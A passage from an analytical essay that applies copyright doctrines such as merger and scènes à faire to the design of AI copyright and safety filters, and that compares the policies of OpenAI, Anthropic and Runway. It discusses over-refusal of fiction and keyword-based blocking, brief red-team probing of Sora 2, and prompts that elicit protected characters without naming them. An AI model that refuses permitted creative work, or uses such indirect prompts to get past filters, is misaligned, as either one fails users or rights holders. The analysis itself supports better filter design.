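In 1993 Joshua Ets-Hokin photographed Skyy's blue vodka bottle for a marketing campaign. Skyy later hired two other photographers and used their pictures as well, and Ets-Hokin sued for infringement. A trial court ruled that his photographs were not original enough for copyright. The Ninth Circuit (2000) reversed, because choosing the lighting, shading, angle and background takes enough creativity. The bottle had no copyright because it was a functional object without a distinctive shape.

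The trial court then ruled for Skyy again on different grounds, and this time the appeal failed. Chief Judge Schroeder (2003) explained in *Ets-Hokin v. Skyy Spirits Inc* that there are few ways to photograph a bottle for an advertisement. Once she set aside whatever followed from the subject and from the conventions of product photography, Ets-Hokin was left with only a thin copyright. Skyy's pictures had only the bottle in common with his, and differed in lighting, angles, shadows, reflections and backgrounds.

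So Skyy did not infringe, even though Ets-Hokin had a valid copyright and Skyy's pictures looked much like his. A filter that compared the photographs would have correctly detected a strong likeness, but it should not have blocked Skyy's pictures for that reason. A company that puts a photograph like Ets-Hokin's on its list of restricted content should set the filter to catch duplicates of that photograph and ignore other photographs of the bottle.

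### Whether merger removes the copyright

In its 2000 ruling, the Ninth Circuit acknowledged that courts disagreed about the legal effect of merger and scènes à faire. It treated both as defences to infringement, so the owner keeps the copyright but cannot enforce it against certain similar works. Aldrich had gone further by holding that copyright did not extend to Morrissey's contest rule at all.

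Pamela Samuelson, in *Reconceptualizing Copyright's Merger Doctrine*, reviewed 150 court decisions and concluded that merger sometimes defeats the copyright itself. The US Copyright Office occasionally refuses to register a work on this ground. In 2004 an appeals court found no copyright in a small program that ink or toner cartridges needed to work in Lexmark's printers. Most often, though, she found that courts treat the work as copyrighted but the copied part as unprotected. A seller of vehicle transmission parts, for example, could copy the part names and numbers from a competitor's catalogue, although the catalogue as a whole was copyrighted.

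This dispute affects whether a filter should block exact copies, such as a text generator's word-for-word reproduction of Morrissey's rule. If merger removes the copyright, the designer can delete the rule from the list of restricted content and allow the output. If Morrissey keeps a thin copyright, as Ets-Hokin did, the filter should block the output because it is virtually identical to the original. Some courts required very close copying when a subject allowed little variation, but Aldrich noted that this stricter standard would not help Procter & Gamble, because its wording was nearly the same.

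The disagreement matters much less for looser imitations, which should be allowed on either view. For close ones, the Ninth Circuit's *17.19 Substantial Similarity* offers a workable compromise. Under its guidance, courts do not protect an expression that is the only way to convey an idea, and they protect indispensable or standard expressions only against virtually identical copying. A designer could follow this by removing expressions of the first kind from the list and keeping the second kind with a much stricter test for a match.

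According to Samuelson, most courts require the copyright owner to show that the defendant took original expression, instead of requiring the defendant to prove merger. Automatic filters usually reverse this burden. The company blocks the output first, and a user who disagrees has to explain why it was free to use, often without knowing which work it supposedly copied.

### How protection changes

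A list of free elements needs regular revision. After the Texas towns of Anna and Savoy adopted a private organisation's model building code as law, Peter Veeck posted the code on his website. The organisation held the copyright, and nobody doubted that there were other ways to write a building code. In 2002 a federal appeals court ruled for Veeck, reasoning that once a town has enacted a text, there is only one way to state the law. The organisation kept its rights in the text as a model code. Samuelson takes the case to show that merger can happen years after an author finishes a work.

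Conventions in fiction usually form more slowly. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) describes filtration as dynamic, because courts apply it as of the time of the alleged infringement. By then, what was once an author's own expression may have become part of a genre. The rule that sunlight kills vampires is a plausible example. Stoker's Dracula walks around London by day, though with weaker powers. The film *Nosferatu* (1922) made daylight fatal, and so many later writers followed it that people now tend to assume the rule comes from folklore.

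Some judges do not accept that the range of free material can grow in this way, and consider only the choices that were open to the first author. Samuelson regards this view as a mistake. Courts still have good reason to apply the idea that it can grow carefully, because a famous character can appear in millions of unauthorised pictures without becoming stock. Pikachu appears often online, but viewers of a cartoon about a boy and his pet do not expect the pet to be Pikachu.

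A character may also become protectable as its creators develop it, a point for which Haviv and colleagues cite the Batmobile ruling. The car's design in the 1966 television series did not directly copy any version in the comics, according to Open Casebook's *4 Subject Matter of Copyright (Week 3)*. Vaguely drawn characters get less protection, so a company that adds a character to its filter after one short appearance should expect the list to cover more than copyright protects at first.

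Some expression loses copyright protection on a known date. Universal's 1931 film of *Dracula*, with Bela Lugosi, is due to enter the public domain in the United States on 1 January 2027. A filter can rightly protect the film's original dialogue only until then.

### When free elements add up

Authors can sometimes own an original selection or arrangement of elements that are individually free to use, so a filter that deletes every common element before comparing what is left can miss protected expression. The Supreme Court recognised this kind of ownership for facts in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about telephone directories. The publisher lost because listing subscribers alphabetically is not original, but a more inventive selection could have had a thin copyright.

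In the same year, the Second Circuit considered a form on which Kregos had listed nine statistics about baseball pitchers to help newspaper readers predict the results of games. Anyone could use the statistics themselves, but the court let him go to trial over his selection because it reflected personal judgement and other compilers could have chosen differently. The court contrasted his form with a doctor's list of the symptoms that identify a disease, which other doctors would need to use. Samuelson thinks the form should also have been free for others to use, since it embodied a method much as Selden's account books did. Kregos eventually lost because the Associated Press had used some different categories, so his protection was narrow even on the court's view.

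The same reasoning applies to stories and pictures, within limits. In the glass jellyfish case, the Ninth Circuit held that a combination of unprotected elements is an original work only if the elements are numerous enough and their selection and arrangement original enough. The sculptor's combination did not meet that standard, but the combination of details that identifies Harry Potter probably would.

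Judge Kaufman ruled against Hoehling but warned that courts that set aside unprotected elements one at a time may "lose sight of the forest for the trees" and overlook wholesale copying. He therefore wanted judges to make sure that two works were not virtually identical before dismissing a claim. A filter needs a similar check. A vampire film might consist of forty familiar scenes in an unusual order. If a generator reproduces all forty in that order, a filter that deletes each familiar scene will have nothing left to compare and will give the complete remake a similarity score of zero.

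### What to ask about a blocked output

A reviewer of a blocked output can turn these rulings into questions. The order of the questions matters, because a reviewer who starts with a general impression of likeness will probably count the stock elements as similarities without noticing.

1. **Which work is the output supposed to copy, and which version of it?** If nobody can name one, there is nothing to compare. The refusal of Dracula in Paris fails here unless OpenAI had a particular film in mind.
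2. **What exactly do the two share?** "A vampire in a cape" is too general. The list should describe the cape.
3. **Which shared elements are facts or come from older, free works?** Set them aside, even if the protected work made them famous.
4. **Which elements would an audience expect from this setting or genre today?** Set these aside too, but keep a note of them for the last question.
5. **Was there a practical alternative for the rest?** If there were only a few, allow anything short of a near-identical copy.
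6. **Does what remains include a substantial amount of one author's own expression?** Consider its importance to the original work as well as its length.
7. **Does the whole combination match more closely than the genre can explain?** Put the stock elements back and compare their selection and order.

Suppose a studio released a vampire film in 2020. Its count wears a black cape lined with a map of Vienna in silver thread, and a breastplate made of old church keys. He greets his guest with "Good evening" and then talks at length about collecting the clocks of the people he has killed. A user who has never seen the film asks a video generator for a vampire welcoming a traveller to his castle. A filter blocks the output, which contains the following elements.

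| Element in the output | What the reviewer finds | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| A castle | Stoker's count lives in one | Free: public domain and standard |
| A black cape | Stoker gave his count a cloak, and later films made capes standard | Free: standard |
| The count's fear of sunrise | A convention that grew up after *Nosferatu* | Free: standard |
| "Good evening" | There are few short ways to greet a guest at night | Free: merger |
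| The silver map and the breastplate of keys | Neither follows from the genre, and a designer had countless alternatives | Probably protected |
| Most of the speech about clocks, word for word | A writer could have given the count any number of other speeches | Protected |

Blocking this video was right, but only because of the last two rows. If the generator had drawn a plain cape and written a new speech, the video should pass, even though the castle, the cape and the sunrise would still match the film. The user's request was acceptable in either case, since it asked for nothing the studio owned.

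American law treats clothing as functional, like the vodka bottle, and protects only decoration that can exist separately from the garment. Anyone may therefore copy the cut of the cape, though the silver map is probably protected. The studio may also have a claim to the count as a character, and the map and keys would help the studio show that he is distinctive.

Another output might have none of the costume or dialogue but follow the film's plot through the same thirty scenes in the same order. If each scene is familiar, the reviewer could clear them all on the first six questions, but not on the seventh unless other vampire films use much the same sequence. To know whether they do, the reviewer needs to have seen some of those films, or at least have a record of what they contain.

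Reasonable reviewers will still disagree about partial matches. If the lining showed a map of Prague instead of Vienna, one reviewer might see only the borrowed idea of a cape with a city inside it, while another might see a lightly altered copy of the studio's design. Looking at the rest of the costume would make this easier to settle. A count with a map of Prague and no breastplate probably shares only the idea with the studio's count, but if he also wears the keys, the resemblance is much stronger.

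## Deciding whether the harm lies in the idea or in the expression

The silver map and the breastplate of keys were worth blocking because a studio owned them. Safety filters have a different purpose and often withhold material that nobody owns. Lawyers developed the idea-expression distinction, scènes à faire and merger to settle disputes about ownership. No court has used these doctrines to decide what a safety filter should block, and nobody seems to have published a detailed attempt to apply them that way. Applying them to safety filters is an argument by analogy, and the analogy fails at an important point.

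The nearest thing to a published comparison is the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave (OpenAI, 2025). It puts dangerous information, creators' rights and private personal data under one heading, "restricted content". If a user asks for the lyrics of a protected song, the model should refuse and offer to analyse the song's themes. If a user asks about methamphetamine, the model may give a general overview, including the chemical components and the dangers, but no quantities, temperatures or durations. Both answers move to a more general level, as in Hand's descriptions of a play. However, OpenAI did not argue for the parallel, and its reasons for the two refusals are quite different.

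### Locating the harm

Copyright leaves ideas free partly because using someone's idea doesn't wrong them. The designer of a safety filter can't assume that ideas are harmless, so they first have to find out what makes an output harmful. One way is to imagine rewording or redrawing the output while keeping its content. The harm lies in the form if this would remove it, and in the information if it would survive any rewording. Some outputs would harm nobody in any version, because only their subject is unpleasant.

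| Where the harm lies | Example | Effect of rewording or redrawing | Nearest counterpart in copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the particular form | A fake nude of a real woman | Giving the figure an invented face removes the harm to her | Protected expression |
| In the information | A working procedure for a weapon | None: the procedure works in any words | None: copyright leaves procedures free |
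| In neither | A murder in a novel | There was no harm to remove | An idea or a stock element |

### Harm in the form

Fake nudes fit the copyright model best. The naked body is an ordinary subject for art, so a filter that blocks all nudity blocks an idea. The harm comes from showing the victim's recognisable face in a picture she never agreed to. Her consent works roughly like a licence, since it can make the same picture acceptable. The match isn't perfect, because a face is not something an author created, but the filter can work in a similar way by comparing the output with one particular person instead of blocking a theme.

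Gore and sex can be shown more or less graphically. The software company Adobe grades gore from mild, with minimal blood and no dead bodies, to graphic, with extensive wounds or viscera shown with some realism. An artist can draw the same battle at any of these grades, so a filter can limit the gore without blocking the battle. Adobe also notes that the nature of a picture, such as whether it is fine art or educational, can significantly change the evaluation. OpenAI handled erotica similarly. If a user asks for a story about two people having sex on a train, its model should write the scene with the tension but without the explicit acts.

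Offensive speech is harder to divide into idea and expression. A slur is partly a matter of wording, but OpenAI's rules also bar a list of reasons for putting Christians in camps, and polite wording would not make that list acceptable because the harm lies in the claim itself. The model may quote a line of antisemitic propaganda if it identifies the line as propaganda and explains why such language dehumanises people. The same line without that framing breaks the rule, although a filter that matched sentences would give both answers the same score.

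American judges have disagreed about whether anyone can separate offensive words from the ideas behind them. In 1971 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Paul Cohen, who had worn a jacket in a Los Angeles courthouse with a vulgar slogan against the military draft. Justice Harlan thought a government could not forbid particular words without a substantial risk of suppressing ideas as well. Seven years later, in a case about a radio broadcast of a George Carlin monologue, Justice Stevens wrote that there were few thoughts, if any, that people could not express in less offensive language. Stevens's view probably holds for blood in an adventure film, which usually still works when the blood is less graphic. Harlan's view seems right for satire, because a caricature may have no point without the insult.

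### Harm in the information

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual term for this kind of harm in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information spreads and either causes harm or enables somebody to cause it. Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by how the information gets across:

- A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
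- An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, such as the idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards something that is already known.
- An evocation hazard comes from the manner of presentation, since a vivid description can affect people in ways that a dry one doesn't. In the terms used above, that is a harm in the form.

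A filter for data hazards has to reverse copyright's priorities. Copyright leaves methods such as Selden's free for everyone to use, but a weapons filter has to withhold methods. A weapon procedure works just as well when someone paraphrases it, translates it into French or turns it into a poem, and a filter that looks only for passages from known manuals will miss all of these versions.

Other parts of copyright law fail for the same reason. Copyright allows independent creation, so a model that worked out a procedure from basic chemistry wouldn't infringe, even if the result matched a secret manual line by line. The procedure would be just as dangerous as one memorised from the manual. Expired copyright isn't a reliable sign of safety either. An explosives handbook from 1900 is in the public domain in the United States, but its methods may still work.

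The two approaches also differ when the user already has the text. OpenAI told its models to comply with limited requests to translate, summarise or correct restricted material that a user supplies, reasoning that someone who already has the material gains little. The models must not fill in missing parts or refine dangerous details. Under copyright law, having a copy of a novel does not give someone the right to publish a translation.

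*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals case, shows that the form in which dangerous information is presented may matter little. Paladin had published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and a man who owned it murdered three people in Maryland, following many of its instructions. When the victims' relatives sued, the court held that the First Amendment did not bar the claim, because detailed instruction in murder differs from advocating crime in the abstract. The ruling is narrow because Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to help criminals. The author had reportedly first written the book as a crime novel and reworked it to suit the publisher. If the novel contained the same instructions, the killer could have used them just as easily.

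Sometimes the information is harmless and only the purpose is dangerous. OpenAI gave the example of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. A user who asks only for its volume gets the formula, but a user who wants help building the bomb, and needs the volume to buy enough explosives, gets a refusal. OpenAI's reason was that helping would implicitly endorse the crime, even though the formula is in any geometry textbook. A copyright filter has no close equivalent, since people can infringe without meaning to.

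Idea hazards raise a more basic problem, because even a general idea may be worth withholding. Alan Cullison, a reporter who obtained an al-Qaeda computer in Kabul, published some of its files in *Inside Al-Qaeda's Hard Drive* (2004). In one of them, a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group became aware of biological and chemical weapons only when its enemies kept expressing concern about how simple they were to make. The memo is some evidence that a general idea can do harm without instructions. But a filter can achieve little by hiding an idea that newspapers already discuss, and it would hinder people trying to prevent attacks. An unpublished idea would be a better candidate for blocking, but a designer can't put it on a list without already knowing it.

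Harmless pieces of information can also become dangerous when combined. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, which Howard Morland had put together from public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication because he thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar material. Kaufman's warning about losing sight of the forest for the trees applies to safety as well, because a filter that checks each fact separately may approve a combination it should have stopped.

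### Merger in reverse

Having only a few ways to express an idea helps the user in copyright but hurts the user in safety. Procter & Gamble could use Morrissey's contest rule because there were so few other ways to write one. Suppose there are also only a few ways to explain how to turn a certain toxin into a weapon, and each includes the step that makes it usable. A copyright court would let people use the wording, but a safety filter may have to withhold every version, which blocks the idea too.

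When an idea can be expressed in many ways, a filter can usually block a harmful expression without blocking the idea. A chemistry teacher can explain why a compound is unstable without giving quantities or assembly steps, so the filter can block explanations that include those details and allow the rest. Similarly, a copyright filter can block a paragraph copied from a chemistry textbook while allowing other explanations of the same chemistry.

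Even when an idea and its expression merge completely, a block isn't always justified. Any warning about which two cleaning products not to mix also reveals which two give off a toxic gas. Manufacturers print the warning on the bottle anyway, because far more people want to avoid the gas than to make it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) recommends a similar exercise for the company's Claude models. Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message, then choose the response that would be best across all of them. If the possible harm is extreme, one dangerous user in a million can be enough reason to decline, but if the harm is small or the benefit large, Claude may help even if most of the people asking have bad intentions.

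Reversed merger could become an excuse for blocking almost anything, because the result depends on how someone describes the topic. Browning faced this problem with the jewelled bee. There is no safe way to explain how to grow a particular pathogen in bulk for an attack, but there are thousands of safe ways to explain how infections spread. An operator who files both under "pathogens" can claim that the whole subject is too dangerous to explain.

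The description should therefore follow what the user asked. The designer can also adapt the trial judge's question to Rosenthal's lawyer and ask whether they can write an answer to this request that the filter would allow. If they can, and a student would learn something from it, the topic has not merged with the danger. The filter should let that answer through, even if it has to stop a more detailed one.

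### Dark themes and stock elements

Most crime, war and horror fiction is harmful in neither form nor information, but filters still block some of it. *Moderation at the Crossroads*, from the University of Chicago Data Science Institute, draws on more than a thousand Reddit posts about moderation in generative AI tools. Fiction writers complained that filters blocked violence in historical and fantasy stories, although users generally said the filters stopped obviously malicious content. These complaints can't establish how common the blocks are, because few people post about a request that worked.

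The doctrine of scènes à faire is useful for these stories, but a safety filter should count stock elements as weak evidence rather than set them aside completely, as a court does. Poison, for example, is standard in detective stories, but real poisoners also ask about it.

Mentioning poison is weak evidence that a user is dangerous. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot for help with a mystery story, and 100 of them want to poison someone. All 100 mention poison, but so do 200,000 of the genuine writers. That means about 1 in 2,000 people who mention poison is dangerous. Now suppose 50 of the dangerous users and 450 of the writers ask for an exact dose. Among the people who ask for a dose, 1 in 10 is dangerous.

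In this example, a user who mentions poison is about five times as likely to be dangerous as the average user, and one who asks for a dose is a thousand times as likely. A filter triggered by the word "poison" would block 200,000 writers to stop 100 dangerous people, none of whom has yet asked for anything useful to a poisoner.

A theme in fiction may sometimes do harm, though the evidence from the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why* is disputed. The series, which is about a girl's suicide, came out at the end of March 2017. *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates in the United States* (Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues, 2019) found that suicides among Americans aged 10 to 17 were about 29% higher than expected that April. *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide following release of 13 Reasons Why* (Romer, 2020) allowed for the existing upward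 trend and found no clear effect. The World Health Organization advises journalists and film-makers to leave out the method and any glamour rather than avoid the subject, so it also draws the line by level of detail.

A few rules apply to fiction without exception. OpenAI's models may not write sexual content involving minors in any story, however literary or restrained. If a user asks for a story about a pupil having sex with a teacher, the model should refuse but may offer one about the psychological and legal consequences, without sexual detail. Even under this rule, a novelist can still write about the subject.

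### A poisoning in a crime novel

Suppose a writer asks a chatbot to draft the murder scene for a novel in which a nephew poisons his aunt at her country house to inherit her money. The table lists what the draft might contain, from the most general content to the most dangerous. It also shows how copyright law would treat each level if the passage came from someone else's recent novel.

| | What the passage contains | Copyright | Safety |
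|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Somebody kills a relative for money | Free: a theme | Allow |
| 2 | A nephew puts poison in his aunt's sherry at a country house | Free: stock elements | Allow |
| 3 | The evening itself, with his small talk, her collapse and the doctor's wrong diagnosis | Protected: the author's own scene | Allow |
| 4 | The name of a real poison and its general effects, as an encyclopaedia might give them | Free: facts | Usually allow |
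| 5 | How he obtained it, how much he used and how he escaped detection, accurately enough for a reader to copy | Facts and method free, though not necessarily the wording | Leave out these details and keep the scene |
| 6 | A complete working procedure that a character recites | Method free, though not necessarily the wording | Withhold |

Hand's series of descriptions also works well for safety filters. A filter can allow a poisoning to be described in increasing detail and stop before the operational levels, rather than accept or reject the whole subject. But the details that matter for copyright differ from those that matter for safety. Copyright protects the nephew's small talk and the doctor's mistake, which endanger nobody, but not the dose, which is a fact and could kill someone. A scene can also be long, vivid and frightening without teaching the reader anything about poison, so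 a filter that measures how detailed a passage is will get the third level wrong.

A reviewer can test a doubtful detail by replacing it. Suppose a novel has a nephew poison his aunt's sherry. If the writer swaps the real poison for an invented one, or the exact amount for "enough", most readers will never notice, because the nephew's nerves and the aunt's last remark matter much more to the scene. If a user rejects every substitute and keeps asking for figures that would work in real life, it seems less likely that the request is for a novel. This doesn't prove that the novel is a pretext, because some novelists care a great deal about accuracy.

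Agatha Christie was one of them. She had worked in a hospital dispensary, and in *The Pale Horse* (1961) she described the symptoms of a real and rather obscure poison. In 1977 a nurse in London who was reading the novel recognised the same symptoms in a seriously ill baby whom doctors could not diagnose. The baby recovered after treatment. A filter that stopped at the third level would have removed the description that helped the nurse. Others could object that naming a little-known poison also helps a poisoner to choose one. That objection is fairly weak for a poison that people can read about in any library, but it gets stronger as the poison gets more obscure and harder to detect.

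Conversations make this harder because a user can collect the operational details gradually. A request for the poison's name seems to belong at the fourth level, and later questions about its taste or how quickly it acts might too. Morland gathered the details for his article in the same way. The filter therefore has to assess what the answers would reveal together, as well as the latest question. It also has to ignore the presentation at the sixth level, since putting quotation marks around a procedure doesn't change what a reader can do with it.

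### What three companies allow

OpenAI adopted something close to the distinction between ideas and expression in February 2025. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* stated that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion as long as the model doesn't cause significant harm, but ruled out detailed instructions for building a bomb. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec barred detailed, actionable steps for harmful activities in any context, including for historical or informational questions. For the crime novel, that would seem to permit the first four levels and forbid the operational details, even to an established author.

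OpenAI revised the document again on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the guidance around five values, including harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. OpenAI also added a subsection on how earlier conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people intend. That could help a novelist who asks for a murder scene in chapter ten, because the first nine chapters are good evidence that the scene is for a novel.

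In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found the red lines unchanged from the old edition and the general approach similar. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't show a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. If he is right, those examples won't help much with the fourth level of the poisoning, where the answer isn't obvious.

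Anthropic relies more on judgement. Its constitution asks Claude to weigh considerations including how likely and severe the harm is, how much Claude's help adds to what is freely available, and whether Claude would be giving step-by-step instructions or general information. When someone asks for a realistic portrayal of a crime, for example, Claude has to weigh the value of the creative work against possible misuse of the information. The constitution also lists refusing to engage with fiction among the familiar failures of an overcautious model. A few hard constraints apply regardless of this weighing. Claude must never help anyone create biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons that could cause mass casualties, even when the request is framed as fiction.

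Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action and contrasts it with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. The rules are more practical for a filter's designer, because a reviewer can more easily check whether an answer contains quantities or actionable steps than whether a model gave the right weight to a novelist's purpose. But a fixed rule also withholds details that are harmless in practice, such as instructions printed on a product's label, unless its writers remember to exempt them.

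Runway, which makes a video generator, deals mostly with harm in the expression. A filmed shootout, for example, teaches viewers very little about using a gun. In its March 2026 usage policy, Runway (2026) described its mission as helping people tell stories and said that automated systems and human reviewers check inputs and outputs for harmful content. *Closing the Gap Between Policy and Practice* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that the company clarified its rules in November after film-makers found the moderation inconsistent or overly restrictive.

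Runway now explicitly accepts sword fights, gunfights and horror sequences. These are stock elements of action and horror films, so the change in effect makes scènes à faire acceptable by default. Runway keeps its stricter limits, including those on non-consensual scenarios, sexualised minors and graphic gore without context. Users can report both acceptable content that the filter blocked and harmful content that it missed.

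Runway's *Building new worlds responsibly* says the company focuses on preventing "inherently harmful" content. That description fits sexualised images of children, which no story can justify, but it fits gore less well, because gore that is acceptable in the right context isn't inherently harmful. Runway's filter therefore still has to distinguish bloody scenes by their purpose, and a clip of a few seconds may not show enough of the story to do that.

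## Choosing what to check and what to do instead of refusing

What Runway's filter can detect in a bloody scene depends on whether it checks the prompt, a single frame or the finished clip. Copyright filters are also limited by what they check, which can be words, statistical similarity or the picture itself. Any of these signals can lead a filter to block a theme that anyone may use along with the protected work.

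### Names and keywords

A list of forbidden words blocks an unprotected theme whenever a listed word also has an innocent use, as "Dracula" does. "Apple" would be another example if the list were meant to protect the computer company's logo. Sora 2 had such lists. After outside testers tried to get forbidden videos out of it, OpenAI adjusted the app's "prompt filters, blocklists, and classifier thresholds".

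In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) provide recent evidence of how much companies rely on names when deciding which prompts to refuse. They work for Sony, which owns famous characters. In March 2026 they gave 14 image generators 1,809 prompts, each aimed at one of 201 characters, celebrities or company logos. Some prompts named the target and others only described its appearance. Three generators, Runway's Gen-4 Image and two of Amazon's, refused about 80% of the prompts with names, which was two to five times their rate for descriptions. The 14 generators refused an average of only 7–8% of the descriptions, although 27–28% of the descriptions produced something recognisable as the target.

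These figures don't measure how often the companies block innocent requests, because every prompt targeted a particular character, person or brand. The researchers also couldn't tell which check had caused a refusal, since the error codes referred only to content moderation. Coverage varied by category too, as the three strictest generators refused hardly any logos, while OpenAI's DALL·E 3 refused logos more often than anything else.

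### Classifiers and embeddings

A prompt classifier learns from examples labelled as allowed or forbidden, so it can flag a request that contains no listed word. But if most of its examples with a cape and a city skyline are forbidden requests for Superman or Batman, it may treat capes and skylines as signs of a forbidden request and refuse a request for a new superhero that includes them.

In tests by Hoag and colleagues, Amazon's Titan Image G2 refused 66% of the 60-word prompts that described superheroes and villains without naming them. Some of those refusals were surely right, because the descriptions aimed at particular characters. The refusals for celebrities are more suspicious. Google's Nano Banana refused 39% of the 30-word descriptions of celebrities, some of which the researchers considered relatively generic. The one for Daniel Craig asks for a tall, lean actor with short dark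 hair, blue eyes and a strong jaw, often with stubble. A filter that refuses this prompt because of its wording blocks a type of man. Generating the image first and withholding it only if it showed Craig's face would be more defensible, but the results don't show which of these Google's system did.

Other filters compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text or a picture, so that items with similar content get similar lists. The usual measure of how close two embeddings *a* and *b* are is their cosine similarity:

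$$s(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The top line multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where each length is the square root of the sum of the list's squared numbers. Two lists in the same proportions score 1, and two lists with no nonzero positions in common score 0.

Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, standing for magic, school and a lightning-shaped scar. (Real ones have hundreds, and none has such a neat meaning.) "Harry Potter" gets (3, 2, 1) and "a boarding school for wizards" gets (3, 2, 0). Their dot product is 9 + 4 + 0 = 13, and their lengths are about 3.74 and 3.61, so the similarity is 13 ÷ 13.49, or about 0.96. A filter with a cut-off of 0.9 would refuse the wizard school prompt, although it contains nothing that Rowling owns. The score is high because both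 share magic and a school, which a court would set aside before comparing them. The scar, which helps to identify her character, makes very little difference to the score.

*Guardians of Generation* (Roy, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines this test with a second one. The system flags a prompt if its similarity to any entry on a list of protected concepts reaches a cut-off, or if a language model classifies it as breaking the policy. The language model can catch requests that the embeddings miss. But either test is enough to flag a prompt, so the language model can't clear the wizard school once the embeddings have flagged it. A designer who worries about false positives could use the embeddings only to select prompts for the language model to check.

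### The finished output

OpenAI checked Sora 2's finished videos partly to catch anything its prompt checks had missed. It scanned the frames, the sound, and written descriptions of the scenes.

Runway normally checks the inputs, generates the video and then checks the result before showing it. McDowell (2026) explains in *Moderation in Real Time* that this won't work for the live video Runway is preparing to offer, because people will watch it while the model is still making it. Runway has therefore designed and tested an extra step that sends frames from the stream to a fast classifier, which takes less than half a second on average, and stops the stream if the classifier finds a problem. A final check covers the whole video before anyone can download or share it, because a frame that looks fine alone may not be fine in context. In Runway's tests, the input check stopped most of the worst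 material, but borderline prompts sometimes produced a glimpse of forbidden content before the stream stopped. McDowell writes about harmful content and doesn't discuss copyright.

Copyright checks are best applied to the output, because any copying would appear there. But an output check can still be a concept-level filter if it tests for the wrong thing. To count recognisable characters, Hoag and colleagues told a model to include any depiction, whether partial, stylised or altered. That instruction suits a survey, but in a filter it would block Shepard's Pooh, many parodies, and pictures whose makers had a licence. Their detector also classified only 68% of its test images correctly.

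### Removing a concept from the model

A company can also change the model itself so that it no longer produces a certain thing, a method researchers call concept erasure. The change is always in effect, regardless of the request.

Removing one concept from a model can damage similar ones, because models don't store concepts separately. In *Erasing More Than Intended*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) tried five erasure methods on the image generator Stable Diffusion. For example, they removed "cat" and then asked for a tiger, or removed one artist's style and asked for a similar artist's. Before any removal, a classifier recognised the similar artist's style in 69% of the pictures. After Receler removed the first artist's style, that fell to 23%. UCE, a gentler method, kept it at 61% but left the removed artist's style recognisable in 21% of pictures, compared with 9% for Receler.

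This is a poor result for copyright purposes, because copyright mostly doesn't protect an artist's style, and removing one style badly damaged others that nobody had asked to remove. The tests may overstate the problem, however, because some erasure methods need a replacement for the concept they remove, and Amara and colleagues gave those methods an empty one. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) compared several kinds of replacement and found that a closely related concept did the least damage to everything else. A company that wants to remove one protected cartoon mouse should therefore probably replace it with a different cartoon mouse.

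Erasure is also slow to reverse when a copyright expires or a licence begins. An operator can delete a name from a list in a minute, but may have to restore and retest a model to bring back an erased character. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, describes controls that act during generation as easier to deploy and reverse. However, these controls leave the model able to draw the character.

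### A plumber in a video game

He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, found that the prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario. They use the term indirect anchoring for cases where generic words produce a known character without naming it. This happens because captions of training pictures often use such words alongside the character's name. A model trained on many pictures of Mario and few of other video game plumbers will tend to draw Mario, without having to copy a particular picture. As Haviv and colleagues point out, the model reproduces the character's identity, which stays the same across new poses, styles and scenes.

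In Hand's terms, the prompt is near the top of the series of descriptions, and the picture is near the bottom. Anyone may use the character type of a plumber in a video game, but the combination of Mario's cap, moustache and overalls is Nintendo's expression. The model added that expression when the user had asked only for the idea, so the mistake occurred between the prompt and the picture.

That is a strong reason to change the output instead of refusing the request. Refusal would stop everyone who wants a plumber in a game, including people who have never played one of Nintendo's. The trial judge's question about jewelled bees is easy to answer here, because a designer can describe any number of acceptable plumbers, such as an old woman in a yellow raincoat or a robot with a wrench for an arm. If an illustrator handed in Mario for the same commission, they would have to draw something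 else, but the client could still have a plumber.

The operator can check the changed picture as well, and withhold it if it still shows Mario. Refusal then remains a last resort that depends on what the model drew. This responds to a rights owner who could object that refusal is safer, since nobody can guarantee that a changed picture will be different enough.

The case is weaker when a prompt describes the design itself. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Mitigating IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI*, had a language model describe six famous characters without naming them. One description is of a cheerful plumber with a thick black moustache, a red cap and shirt, blue overalls and a background of mushroom-shaped houses. Human judges found Mario in 95% of the pictures that Midjourney made from such prompts. Nintendo doesn't own any single detail, but it very nearly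 owns the combination, so the user has asked for more than an idea. The operator can still offer a plumber without that combination.

### Rewriting the request and steering the picture

He and colleagues also tested whether a system could avoid the character and still give users the general thing they asked for. They chose 50 popular characters, including Batman, Elsa and Pikachu, and used two scores:

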